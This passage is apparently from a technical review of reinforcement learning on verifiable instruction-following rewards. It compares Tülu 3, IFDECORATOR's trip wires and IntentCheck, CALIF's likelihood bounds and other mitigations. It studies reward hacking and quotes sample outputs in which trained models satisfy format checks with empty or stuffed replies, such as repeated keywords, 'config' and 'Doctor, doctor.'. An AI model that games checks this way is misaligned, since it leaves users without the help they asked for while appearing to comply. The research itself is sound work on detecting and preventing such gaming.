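Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Tülu 3*. According to *IFDECORATOR*, they were also the first to study what goes wrong when the rewards come from checks on instructions. Their models learned to meet surface requirements while ignoring what the user wanted. Lambert and colleagues dealt with this by stopping training when the model's general abilities began to decline.

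A year later, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model much harder on directives. The table compares three versions of it.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| As released, after RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| After IF-RLVR instead | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

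AlpacaEval 2 consists mostly of ordinary requests, and an LLM judge compares the model's answers with those of another model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

The released model gained only 1.3 points on IFEval, and its AlpacaEval score rose slightly. The IF-RLVR model gained 11.1 points on IFEval but lost 12.2 on AlpacaEval, more than a third of its score. This fits the idea that the harm grows with the gain on the checks, but the two models also differ in other ways, such as the inclusion of mathematics in the released model's RLVR stage.

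Pyatkin and colleagues show one answer from an overoptimized model. The prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more for every 1 yuan it cuts from the price. The user asks which price cut gives the highest daily profit. The prompt also requires at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", at least six highlighted sections, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model's response was those five words repeated in bold.

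The right answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan. A model could state this in one line and still have over 900 words left to explain the algebra and include the keywords. The minimum length did not prevent keyword stuffing, because repeated keywords count towards it.

### Trip wires

*IFDECORATOR* measures how often a model does this by using *trip wires*, prompts that tempt the model to take a known shortcut. One directive asks for a title in double angle brackets and gives `<<title>>` as an example. A model takes the shortcut if it copies the example instead of writing a title. A verifier that looks only for paired brackets accepts either answer.

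The trip wires look for four kinds of shortcut:

- copying a placeholder, such as "[name]", without filling it in;
- writing dummy list entries, such as "bullet 2";
- repeating a letter or word to reach a required count, as in "p p p";
- copying the markers for sections without writing the sections.

Each trap prompt has its own list of patterns, and a program searches the response for them. The *macro hack rate* is the share of trap prompts on which at least one pattern matches:

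$$\text{hack rate} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{I \in T}\;\max_{d \in D_I} d(I, y_I)$$

Here *T* is the set of trap prompts, *D*ᵢ is the list of patterns for prompt *i*, and *y*ᵢ is the model's response. Each *d* is 1 if its pattern matches and 0 otherwise, so a response with three shortcuts counts only once.

These detectors are syntactic checks too. They work because they only have to detect failures that the researchers already know about, which is easier than identifying a good answer. They would probably miss a response like "config", because it doesn't copy or repeat anything. The hack rate doesn't measure how often a model takes shortcuts on ordinary prompts, since the researchers designed the traps to provoke shortcuts.

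The trip wires do not affect the reward. If they did, training would favour responses that avoid the listed patterns, and the model could switch to another kind of empty response that the patterns miss. The hack rate would then fall even if the answers had not improved. *IFDECORATOR* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with a reward from scripts alone, its hack rate rose from 25.6% before training to a peak of 65.7%. Hack rates were also high in a run with a KL penalty but no check on the request.

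One of the paper's examples is a request to classify a restaurant review as negative or positive and explain why. The reviewer had found the restaurant permanently closed. The directives required capital letters, fewer than three uses of "y", and at least two pieces of italic text, with "ITALIC TEXT" as an example. The trained model answered "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY". It could have met the same directives by answering "A. *NEGATIVE*, BECAUSE THE RESTAURANT HAS *CLOSED*".

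### What the fall from 14.53% to 7.60% compares

*IFDECORATOR* reports that IntentCheck, an added judge of whether the response fulfils the request, cut the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. These numbers belong to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before any of this training and after the full method, as the paper's plot of IFEval scores against hack rates makes clear:

| Model | IFEval | Hack rate |
|---|---:|---:|
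| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, original | 79.5% | 14.5% |
| Same model after the full method | 87.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, original | 72.6% | 25.6% |
| Same model, trained without IntentCheck | 90.0% | 27.6% |
| Same model after the full method | 83.7% | 5.5% |

The full method also includes new training prompts and other criteria graded by a language model, so the 32B comparison cannot isolate the effect of IntentCheck. The 7B rows come closer to doing so because they include a model trained without IntentCheck. That model had both the highest IFEval score and the highest hack rate of the five.

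However, its hack rate was only two points above the original model's and far below the script-only run's peak of 65.7%. The number of new shortcuts a model learns therefore seems to depend a lot on the training setup and when training stops.

The original models also took shortcuts. Their hack rates ranged from 11.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 31.4% for Qwen3-8B, so a trained model's hack rate is hard to interpret without the original model's rate.

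### Five models before and after

Yoon and colleagues ran a more systematic test with five model settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B. They trained each on a reward from verifiers alone, then tested it on IFBench. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers from 1 to 10.

On average, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 and response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Both changes occurred in every setting, so the result does not depend on one unlucky training run. All five models are small, though, and larger ones may lose less quality.

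The answers of Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning shrank from an average of 485 tokens to 152.

Yoon and colleagues also measured how likely the original model would have been to give each answer if it had seen only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability per token fell from −1.50 to −5.91. Converting these averages back to probabilities gives

$$e^{-1.50} \approx 0.22 \qquad e^{-5.91} \approx 0.003$$

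The probability of a typical token in the answer fell from about 1 in 4 to about 1 in 370. Following an odd directive makes text less likely, even if the quality is no lower. But the answers also became shorter and got worse ratings, so the directives alone probably don't explain the drop.

One model was asked to explain relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Before training, it wrote ten sentences of physics. After training, it wrote one sentence about objects moving close to the speed of light and added "Every sentence ends with an emoji."

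### Which directives did the most harm

The formula for the ideal model predicts the most harm where the passing rate rises a lot and passing responses are much worse than failing ones. Yoon and colleagues divided their results by IFBench's categories for format, counts, sentences and words. Before training, responses satisfied word-level directives, such as the limit on repeating any word, least often. After training, these directives showed the largest gain in satisfaction and the largest loss of quality, and responses to them were markedly shorter.

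For Tülu 3 8B, Pyatkin and colleagues report satisfaction scores for the same four categories:

| IFBench category | Before IF-RLVR | After IF-RLVR | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 41.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 29.1 |
| Sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 | 23.4 |
| Counts | 45.3 | 53.1 | 7.8 |

Both sets of results fit the prediction, but they don't test its two parts separately. Pass rates rose most for word-level directives, many of which are also easier to satisfy with a very short reply. A better test would compare directives that had similar gains but differ in how much they favour short replies.

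Part of the loss may also be unavoidable. Useful answers rarely satisfy a rule against repeating words, so the only passing response among the eight the model samples for a prompt may be almost empty. GRPO would make that response more likely.

### Released models

Developers rarely train a model on directives alone. Ai2 trained OLMo 3, its family of open models, with reinforcement learning on several kinds of task, including verifiable instructions. Ai2 also released the checkpoints from just before this stage, taken after *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

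Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs of checkpoints on IFBench. In each pair, the model satisfied more constraints after reinforcement learning, but its response quality was lower. Its answers were also less likely given the request without the constraints.

The same pattern therefore exists in models that people can download. The OLMo models are weaker evidence about the cause than the five training runs, because training on the other tasks may also have changed how they answer. Training on mathematics, for example, rewards a correct final answer whether or not the explanation is helpful.

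### Worse answers where the old ones already passed

Some of the drop in quality could come from obeying difficult instructions more often. To examine this, Yoon and colleagues split the responses of their five trained models by whether the original model had passed the same prompt. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points when a failure became a pass, and by 1.26 when the model passed both before and after training.

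One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original model defined the terms but left out the marker. Its response failed the check and was rated 5. The trained model wrote the marker and the four names without any definitions. Its response passed, but the rating fell to 1. In the code-explanation example, the original explanation had already passed the check, and training replaced it with "config".

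In the ideal model, training does not change the relative odds of any two passing responses to the same prompt. Let *q*₁ be the average quality of the responses that pass and *q*₀ the average quality of those that fail. Training changes neither average, so the expected changes in quality are

$$\text{pass to pass: } q_1 - q_1 = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{fail to pass: } q_1 - q_0$$

A loss of 2.05 points where a failure became a pass could therefore just mean that passing responses were already worse than failing ones. Neither the ideal model nor the effect of following the directive on quality can explain the loss of 1.26 points on prompts where both responses passed. The original model had followed the same directive and given a better answer, so this loss was avoidable.

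One explanation is that the models learned a general habit, such as giving very short answers, instead of learning to follow each directive separately. Short answers satisfy many verifiers, so the reward would strengthen the habit on many training prompts. The models could then apply it to new prompts, including those where their answers before this training would have passed.

The averages also support this explanation. About 45% of the trained models' responses passed. Even if each had lost 2.05 points, they would account for only 0.92 of the overall loss of 1.55 points, so the 55% that failed must have lost more than a point on average. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from five models, and some of the failed responses may have met one of two directives, for which training gives partial credit. Still, if a model gave up quality only when this helped it pass, its failed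 responses would not show such a loss.

The ideal model can also be wrong for other reasons. Training without a strong KL penalty can make the most common kind of passing response even more common, without any transfer between prompts. The IFBench results cannot separate this effect from a general habit. A general habit learned in training should also appear on tasks that have little to do with the training directives.

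### Other kinds of instruction

Yoon and colleagues tested the same five settings on three benchmarks that use *rubrics*, lists of criteria written for each prompt. The trained models beat their original versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. One benchmark, ComplexBench, scores different kinds of requirement separately. The table shows its scores before and after training for requirements about meaning, for usefulness and factual accuracy, and for format and length.

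| Model | Meaning | Usefulness and accuracy | Format and length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.6 → 47.4 | 51.1 → 40.9 | 50.7 → 50.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 60.1 → 57.0 | 54.9 → 50.9 | 51.5 → 55.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.5 → 58.4 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 55.6 → 56.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 67.4 → 66.5 | 63.3 → 62.6 | 57.7 → 63.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.8 → 56.4 | 58.9 → 50.0 | 51.4 → 55.4 |

Format scores rose in four settings and barely changed in the fifth, so the models learned something that carries over to a new benchmark. Scores for meaning and usefulness fell in all five. Scores for word choice, which are not in the table, also fell in every setting, although the training data included many directives about words.

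Qwen3-4B with reasoning did best. It accounts for six of the 14 improvements, and its losses on meaning and usefulness were less than a point. A stronger model that can plan its answer may satisfy verifiers without giving up as much content. One model is too little evidence to be sure, and even leading models that reason at length gave some empty answers on IFBench.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit on what models learn from IFTrain. In the paper's own benchmark, models draft a document from a topic and, in most tasks, an outline. The benchmark checks the document's content as well as its form. Training on IFTrain barely improved scores on this benchmark and made the models worse on AdvancedIF, one of the three benchmarks Yoon and colleagues used.

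### How an answer begins

To look for side effects in mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on IFTrain's directives with an all-or-nothing reward. They then gave the models up to 32 attempts at each of a set of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. As training went on, the share of problems that the models solved at least once fell, whether they had 4 attempts or 32.

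The models also changed how they began their answers, from often starting with a step-by-step derivation to usually stating an answer straight away after enough training. Checkpoints with more of these direct openings solved fewer problems.

To locate the change, Wei and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same partial answers and compared their next-token probabilities. The difference was largest at the first token. On AIME, it was about 70 times as large there as in the interior of the answer for one model, and 107 times for the other.

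The trained models' most likely first token had been unlikely before training. In the two original models, its median rank was about 14 and 18, and its average probability was 1.9% and 0.4%, respectively. At other positions, training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely in the original models.

A reward from verifiers could favour direct answers, because a derivation adds words, sentences and numbers, any of which may break a directive. The training prompts contain such directives, but the AIME problems do not. These models seem to have learned to be brief in general, since a model that had learned when to be brief would still derive its answers on AIME.

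To test whether the link between direct openings and fewer solutions was a coincidence, Wei and colleagues also altered the openings as the models wrote. This changed how often the models found a correct solution. The models had therefore become less likely to start in a way that lets them use their mathematical ability, rather than simply losing that ability.

### Training on mathematics afterwards

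Later training may not easily remove a bad habit. Wei and colleagues continued training one of the directive-trained models on mathematics for 20 steps. The model improved, with the share of problems on which every attempt failed falling from 65.6% to 50.8%. But step-by-step openings did not return to the level of a model trained only on mathematics. Almost no problems had both correct and incorrect attempts by then, as described earlier, so GRPO had little training signal.

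Reversing the order caused a different problem, because a model trained first on mathematics lost much of its gain in mathematics when it then trained on directives. A KL penalty strong enough to preserve most of that gain also gave the smallest improvement on directives.

Some of this may result from training on verifiable rewards in general, not just from training on instruction checks. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on mathematics alone, its average success on IFEval rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of IFEval prompts it passed at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. The model became more consistent, but it failed all 32 attempts on more prompts.

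Wei and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the drop in mathematics performance and the change in openings may vary from run to run. However, the shift at the first token appeared in both models.

### Abilities that survive

Tülu 3 8B hardly changed on easier mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell from 84.3 to 83.2 after IF-RLVR, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,319 test problems. Its MMLU score fell from 68.7 to 66.4. This loss is small but probably real, since the test has about 14,000 questions. Its score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, went from 68.7 to 68.9.

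These scores are consistent with the large fall on AlpacaEval. GSM8K scores only the final number and MMLU only the chosen option, so a model can keep its score on both while its explanations become much thinner. AlpacaEval compares whole answers. The model seems to have retained most of its knowledge but included less of it in its answers. The judge may also have preferred longer answers, in which case the fall exaggerates the harm.

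The contrast with AIME is harder to explain. AIME problems are much more difficult than those in GSM8K, so leaving out the derivation should lower accuracy more. The two tests also started from different models. Tülu 3 8B had already learned how to respond to users from many example answers. Wei and colleagues started from models without Tülu's post-training, and the way those models answered may have been easier to change. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same model.

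In *SciIF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following in science, reinforcement learning with the benchmark's verifiers raised the rate at which a model met individual directives from 5.0% to 11.7%. The share of correct answers also rose slightly, from 24.3% to 25.7%. That increase is too small to show that the training improved the model's science, but there is no sign of a trade-off between following directives and answering correctly.

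The type of instruction may explain the difference. One of the largest gains in *SciIF* was on conventions for symbols and constants, where success rose from 5.9% to 24.5%. A model has more chances to follow such a convention when it works through the problem, so an empty reply has less of an advantage than under a word limit.

The version of Qwen3-8B trained on *SciIF* also improved on IFEval, passing 450 of 541 prompts, up from 435. It passed 48 prompts that the original model had failed, so it must also have failed 33 that the original had passed. *SciIF* attributes the gains partly to the model adding less conversational text and elaboration when a prompt demanded a strict format. This helps a user who wants only a title, but for the parent asking about a fever, the omitted elaboration may include the advice they need.

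## Adding a separate check that the request was answered

Developers can stop models from neglecting the request by keeping the verifiers and adding a signal that depends on the answer. That signal can come from a reward model, an LLM judge or the model's probabilities before training. Developers must also decide how to combine it with the verifiers, because it may be too weak to protect the answers or so strong that it cancels what the model learns from the verifiers.

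### A bonus from a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues used an openly available reward model from the Tülu 3 project, which scores the general quality of a response. If *V* is the reward from the verifiers and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \tau \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \tau \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

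They set the threshold τ to 7, which is about the average score this reward model gives.

The bonus is large compared with the verifier reward. In the table, the parent's two directives (under 80 words, "doctor" at least twice) have equal weights that add up to 1.

| Reply to the parent | *V* | Above the threshold? | *F* |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Useful, meets both directives | 1 | Yes | 2 |
| Useful, but says "doctor" only once | 0.5 | Yes | 1.5 |
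| "Doctor, doctor." | 1 | No | 0.5 |
| Useful, but meets neither directive | 0 | Yes | 0 |

With verifiers alone, "Doctor, doctor." would score higher than the useful reply that says "doctor" once. The bonus reverses that order. A useful reply that meets neither directive still scores zero.

The results for Tülu 3 8B show what the bonus saved and what it cost:

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
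|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifiers alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifiers and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

With the bonus, the model lost 1.9 points on AlpacaEval instead of 12.2, but it kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call the instruction-following scores "slightly lower", which understates a 14.6-point drop on IFBench. Shorter training may explain some of that drop, since this run had 1,100 steps and theirs typically had about 2,000. AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary requests, so its score doesn't show whether the model still gives empty answers when a prompt contains an awkward directive.

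This trade-off is likely whenever the reward model prefers ordinary answers. Such a model would probably rate a normal tiramisu recipe above one that never repeats a word. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports the reverse effect, where training with a preference reward model improved nearly every other benchmark but lowered IFEval scores. The paper attributes the drop mainly to an overlap between the training prompts and IFEval's, but adds that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict instructions.

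Models can learn to exploit a reward model too. When Reflection trained Beam on open-ended conversation, an early version of the recipe improved the model at first, but the model's scores then collapsed as it exploited the reward model. A threshold limits this because scores of 7.1 and 12 earn the same bonus, but a model can still learn to reach 7 by exploiting the reward model.

*GLM-4.5* (2025) combines fixed rules, a reward model and a critique model, and attributes less reward hacking and steady gains in instruction following to this combination. Its evidence is a training curve that rises with the reward, which can't show how much each part contributed.

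### Making the answer a condition

The reward-model bonus still lets an empty reply earn something. *IFDECORATOR* removes that possibility with IntentCheck, in which an LLM judge decides yes or no whether the response fulfils the request. The final reward is

$$R = V_T \wedge V_H$$

where *V*_T is the judge's verdict and *V*_H is 1 only if the response passes every script and every criterion that a language model grades. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failure anywhere makes the reward 0.

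"Doctor, doctor." therefore earns 0, and so does the useful reply that says "doctor" once. Training no longer favours the empty reply, but it doesn't favour the useful one either. The model learns only from groups in which at least one response gets everything right.

The researchers therefore chose prompts that were difficult but possible. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write eight responses to each candidate and kept the prompt if one to four passed. After five rounds of adding directives and retesting, they had 7,324 suitable prompts and 10,772 on which every response failed. After training, the 7B model scored 83.7% on IFEval with this selection and 79.1% without it. But they measured the pass rate without IntentCheck, so a prompt could look feasible even if only empty answers had passed.

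The judge must answer "no" if the response fails to meet the request's objectives, is logically incoherent, doesn't suit the type of request, or is unsafe. The template apparently gives the judge the instruction without its hard directives. This keeps the verdict separate from word counts, but a judge that isn't given the parent's 80-word limit may require more detail than the limit allows.

*IFDECORATOR* criticises reward-model bonuses for creating a trade-off between instruction following and general ability. IntentCheck involves a trade-off too, since the 7B model trained with the full method took far fewer shortcuts than the one trained without IntentCheck but scored 6.3 points lower on IFEval. The model without IntentCheck probably earned some of those extra points through shortcuts that no user would want. The full method barely changed the 7B model's average on 12 general benchmarks,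 which was 67.0 before training and 67.2 after.

That result depended on a capable judge. When the judge was a 7B model, the hack rate still fell substantially, but the general average dropped to 64.7. Judging also took a lot of compute. The 7B training runs used eight GPUs for the model and another eight for the judge, which graded the soft criteria as well as whether the response answered the request.

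Reflection uses the same kind of double condition for Beam. It generated directives, each with a Python verifier, and combined them with real requests from WildChat. A response gets a reward of 1 only if it passes the verifier and a judge finds that it genuinely addressed the request. Reflection says it requires both because training on verifiers alone makes the model circumvent the underlying task.

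Reflection gives no figures for a run without the judge, so its statement reports a developer's experience, not a controlled result. Beam gained 24.7% on IFBench during reinforcement learning, but that gain also reflects other instruction-following training, including prompts with about 22 criteria each that a judge graded. Still, Beam's use of the double condition shows that using a judge is practical in at least one very large training run.

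### Repairing the answers later

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA first trained the model with verifiers and no reward model, then relied on later training to restore the quality of its answers. According to the paper, verifier training can lower scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, while later training on human preferences has a negligible effect on instruction following. NVIDIA could therefore maximize instruction following first, and the model reached 83.13% on IFBench.

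One of the later stages is *distillation*, in which the model learns to match the token probabilities of stronger teachers. The teachers were other checkpoints from the same project, each chosen for a particular skill. Distillation raised the score on ArenaHard's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps.

This is good evidence that a model can regain its ability to answer ordinary requests, but weaker evidence that it can do so when requests contain awkward directives. A model could recover fully on ArenaHard and still drop its explanation, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did, when a prompt requires exactly five numbers.

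### How CALIF works

Yoon and colleagues designed CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) to keep responses answering the request during verifier training, without using a judge or a reward model. It estimates how likely the response is given the request alone, a term that the verifier reward omits.

The method has four steps:

1. Before training, sample two responses from the reference policy for each training prompt: *y*₀ with the directives in the prompt, and *y*₁ with the request alone.
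2. Give the reference policy only the request and calculate how likely each response is, averaged over its tokens.
3. Use the value for *y*₀ as a lower bound, ℓ₀, and the value for *y*₁ as an upper bound, ℓ₁.
4. During training, calculate the same average for every new response and adjust its reward according to where it falls.

The average log-likelihood of a response *y* is

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

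where |*y*| is the number of tokens and *y*_{<t} stands for the tokens before token *t*. The directives *c* do not appear. If they did, "Doctor, doctor." could look likely simply because the prompt had asked for the word "doctor".

The lower bound represents how well the model dealt with the request before training, when it also had directives to follow. The upper bound represents its natural answer without them. With *r* as the fraction of directives that the response met, the reward is

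$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

A response between the bounds that meets no directives earns 0. Yoon and colleagues set α to 0.1. Because both bounds come from random samples, ℓ₀ can be higher than ℓ₁. In that case there is no bonus, and the response earns *r* up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

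Suppose the bounds for the parent's prompt are −1.6 and −0.9. These bounds and the likelihoods below are invented, but all three replies meet both directives.

| Reply | ℓ | Position | Reward |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| "Doctor, doctor." | −6.0 | Below the lower bound | 1 |
| Calm advice in 75 words | −1.2 | Between the bounds | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| "See a doctor." 26 times | −0.3 | Above the upper bound | 0 |

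The third reply has 78 words, so it passes the length check. It scores high on likelihood because each repetition is easy to predict from the ones before it.

### Why a small bonus can be enough

A useful reply that says "doctor" only once would score 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, still less than the 1 that "Doctor, doctor." scores. CALIF's bonus is too small to reverse that order, unlike the bonus in Pyatkin and colleagues' formula.

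Even a small bonus can have a strong effect because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose all eight replies in a group meet both directives and four of them earn a bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 1.1 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages. This may be why quality stayed near its original level at every value of α that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

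The bonus has less effect when the replies also differ in their verifier scores. In a group of eight, two useful replies that meet both directives get an advantage of about +1.2, two copies of the empty reply "Doctor, doctor." get about +0.8, and four useful replies that meet one directive get about −1.0. Training would still make the empty reply more likely. CALIF weakens the incentive to give such replies but doesn't remove it, whereas a double condition like Beam's would give them no reward if the judge caught them.

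CALIF adds little computation. Training with a KL penalty already keeps the reference policy in memory, and calculating the likelihood of a finished response takes one pass through that model, without generating text. Two reference responses per prompt come to about 190,000 for the whole training set, compared with about three million responses in a typical training run.

### What CALIF preserved

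Yoon and colleagues trained the same five model settings with CALIF as with verifiers alone. The averages on IFBench were:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifiers alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF achieved about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction with no loss of average quality. But the answers were not much better than before, and 4.59 out of 10 is still a low rating.

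GPT-5.6 Sol also compared answers from the two kinds of training side by side, in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first or second position. It chose CALIF's answer in 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and the other answer in 222. The remaining 213 were ties or had verdicts that changed with the order.

The gains in satisfaction came with little loss of quality. On prompts where the original model had failed the check and the CALIF model passed, ratings fell by an average of 0.28 points, compared with 2.05 for verifiers alone. Where both the original and the trained model passed, ratings stayed level. After verifier training, the model had answered the request for definitions of musical forms with only a list of names. The CALIF model defined each form and used the required "!?!?" marker, and its answer was rated 6, one point higher than the original model's. On the code-explanation prompt,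 it explained the code instead of answering "config".

CALIF also improved results on the three rubric-based benchmarks, beating the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on verifiers alone did so in only 14. CALIF beat verifier training in 41 of the 45, and the four exceptions were all scores for format and length. Training on verifiers alone is therefore still the better choice for a developer who cares only about format.

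### Why likelihood needs two bounds

A simpler method is to reward every response in proportion to its likelihood. Yoon and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B by adding 0.1 × *e*^ℓ to the reward of any response that met at least one directive. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell to 1.91, even lower than with verifiers alone. The answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, close to the limit of 2,048. They also became very repetitive, with only 17.7% of pairs of neighbouring tokens unique, compared with 71.3% for the original model.

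Repetition raises the average because each repeated token is easy to predict. If a 50-token answer averages −1.5 per token and the model adds 450 repeated tokens at −0.1 each, the average becomes

$$\frac{50 \times (-1.5) + 450 \times (-0.1)}{500} = -0.24$$

The answer has gained no information, but it now looks far more likely.

Researchers already knew of this weakness. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) repeated the last four tokens of a text and found that a language model assigned each further repetition a higher probability. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes a *likelihood trap*. People's ratings of a text generally rose with the probability a model assigned to it, but only up to a point, and the most likely sentences were surprisingly poor.

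CALIF's upper bound is meant to keep the model out of this trap, and its lower bound discourages empty replies. Yoon and colleagues removed each bound in turn:

| Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Log-likelihood | Length in tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifiers alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
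| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, "Doctor, doctor." would earn the same bonus as good advice, and the model behaved almost exactly as it did with verifiers alone. Without the upper bound, answers became longer and lost about half a point of quality, a much smaller loss than from removing the lower bound.

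Each bound normally comes from a single random response. To test whether this matters, Yoon and colleagues sampled eight responses of each kind and used the uncertainty in their averages to build one narrower range and one wider one. The two ranges gave quality scores of 4.04 and 4.00 and satisfaction scores of 28.67 and 30.67, so the exact position of the bounds made little difference on average.

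A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as CALIF. With β = 0.05, the highest value tested, quality stayed at 3.98 but constraint satisfaction rose by less than a point, compared with 6.56 points for CALIF at about the same quality. The KL penalty discourages any departure from the model's old responses to the full prompt, including changes needed to follow directives it previously failed to follow. CALIF lets the model change its wording as long as the response remains about as plausible an answer to the request. CALIF also worked without any KL penalty.

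### CALIF against a judge

An LLM judge can assess an answer more directly than a likelihood can. Yoon and colleagues therefore replaced CALIF's range with a judge and gave the same bonus of 0.1 to responses that met at least one directive and scored above the judge's average. One version used the original model as its own judge, and the other used the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Model and source of the bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
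|---|---:|---:|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B, its own judge | 28.11 | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, its own judge | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |

The judges produced higher quality in three of the four comparisons. They had an advantage on quality because they used the same rating instructions in training that GPT-5.6 Sol used in the final evaluation. CALIF had higher constraint satisfaction in all four comparisons. Across all 11 measures, including the rubric-based benchmarks, CALIF scored best on 10 for Tülu and 7 for Qwen3-4B, although some of its leads were smaller than the variation between runs.

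This test covers only a small bonus. Yoon and colleagues did not compare CALIF with the larger reward of +1 or −0.5, or with a double condition like IntentCheck, which would have penalised empty answers much more. The results therefore show that CALIF can compete, at a lower cost, with one way of using a judge. A developer who can afford a strong judge may still get better answers by using one.

### When likelihood misleads

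All five CALIF settings used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may write better answers under awkward directives, which would make the protection less necessary, or they may find shortcuts that stay within the bounds.

One such shortcut is a plausible but wrong answer. "Fevers are common in babies and usually pass in a day or two, so you can wait" sounds like an ordinary reply to a worried parent, and a small model may assign it a high probability. But it is dangerous advice for an eight-week-old. CALIF could give it the full bonus, while a judge with enough medical knowledge would reject it.

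CALIF can also penalise good responses. Suppose a trained model answered exactly as the reference policy does when there are no directives. Its response and *y*₁ would be two random draws from the same distribution, so the new response would exceed the upper bound about half the time and get no reward. This should happen less often in practice, because following a directive usually makes a response less likely. But when the directive is to copy the request without answering it, the copy is easy to predict after its first few words, so a correct response could exceed the bound and get no reward.

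The lower bound depends on the quality of the reference policy's own answer. If that policy ignores a strange directive and writes an ordinary reply, the bound may be too high for any response that follows the directive to earn the bonus. If it abandons the request instead, the bound becomes too low. With DeepSeek's "No. 0 1 2 3 4" as *y*₀, for example, CALIF would base the bound on a very poor reply, and similar replies could earn the bonus.

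## Replacing or supplementing code with judges and rubrics

CALIF rewards a plausible answer to the request, but it still scores the directives with code alone, so a response gets no reward for following a directive to use a calm tone. To reward soft directives like this one, developers need a judge that can assess them. Some developers use a language model only for the directives that code cannot check. Others have a model write a rubric or checklist for each prompt and then grade every response against it.

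### Code for hard directives, a reasoning model for soft ones

*VerIF* divides the directives between two checkers:

1. Programs check the hard directives. The code verdict is 1 only if the response passes every program.
2. QwQ-32B reads all the soft directives at once. Its verdict is 1 only if the response meets all of them.
3. The reward is the average of the two verdicts.

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Code}(y, C_h) + \text{Judge}(y, C_s)\big]$$

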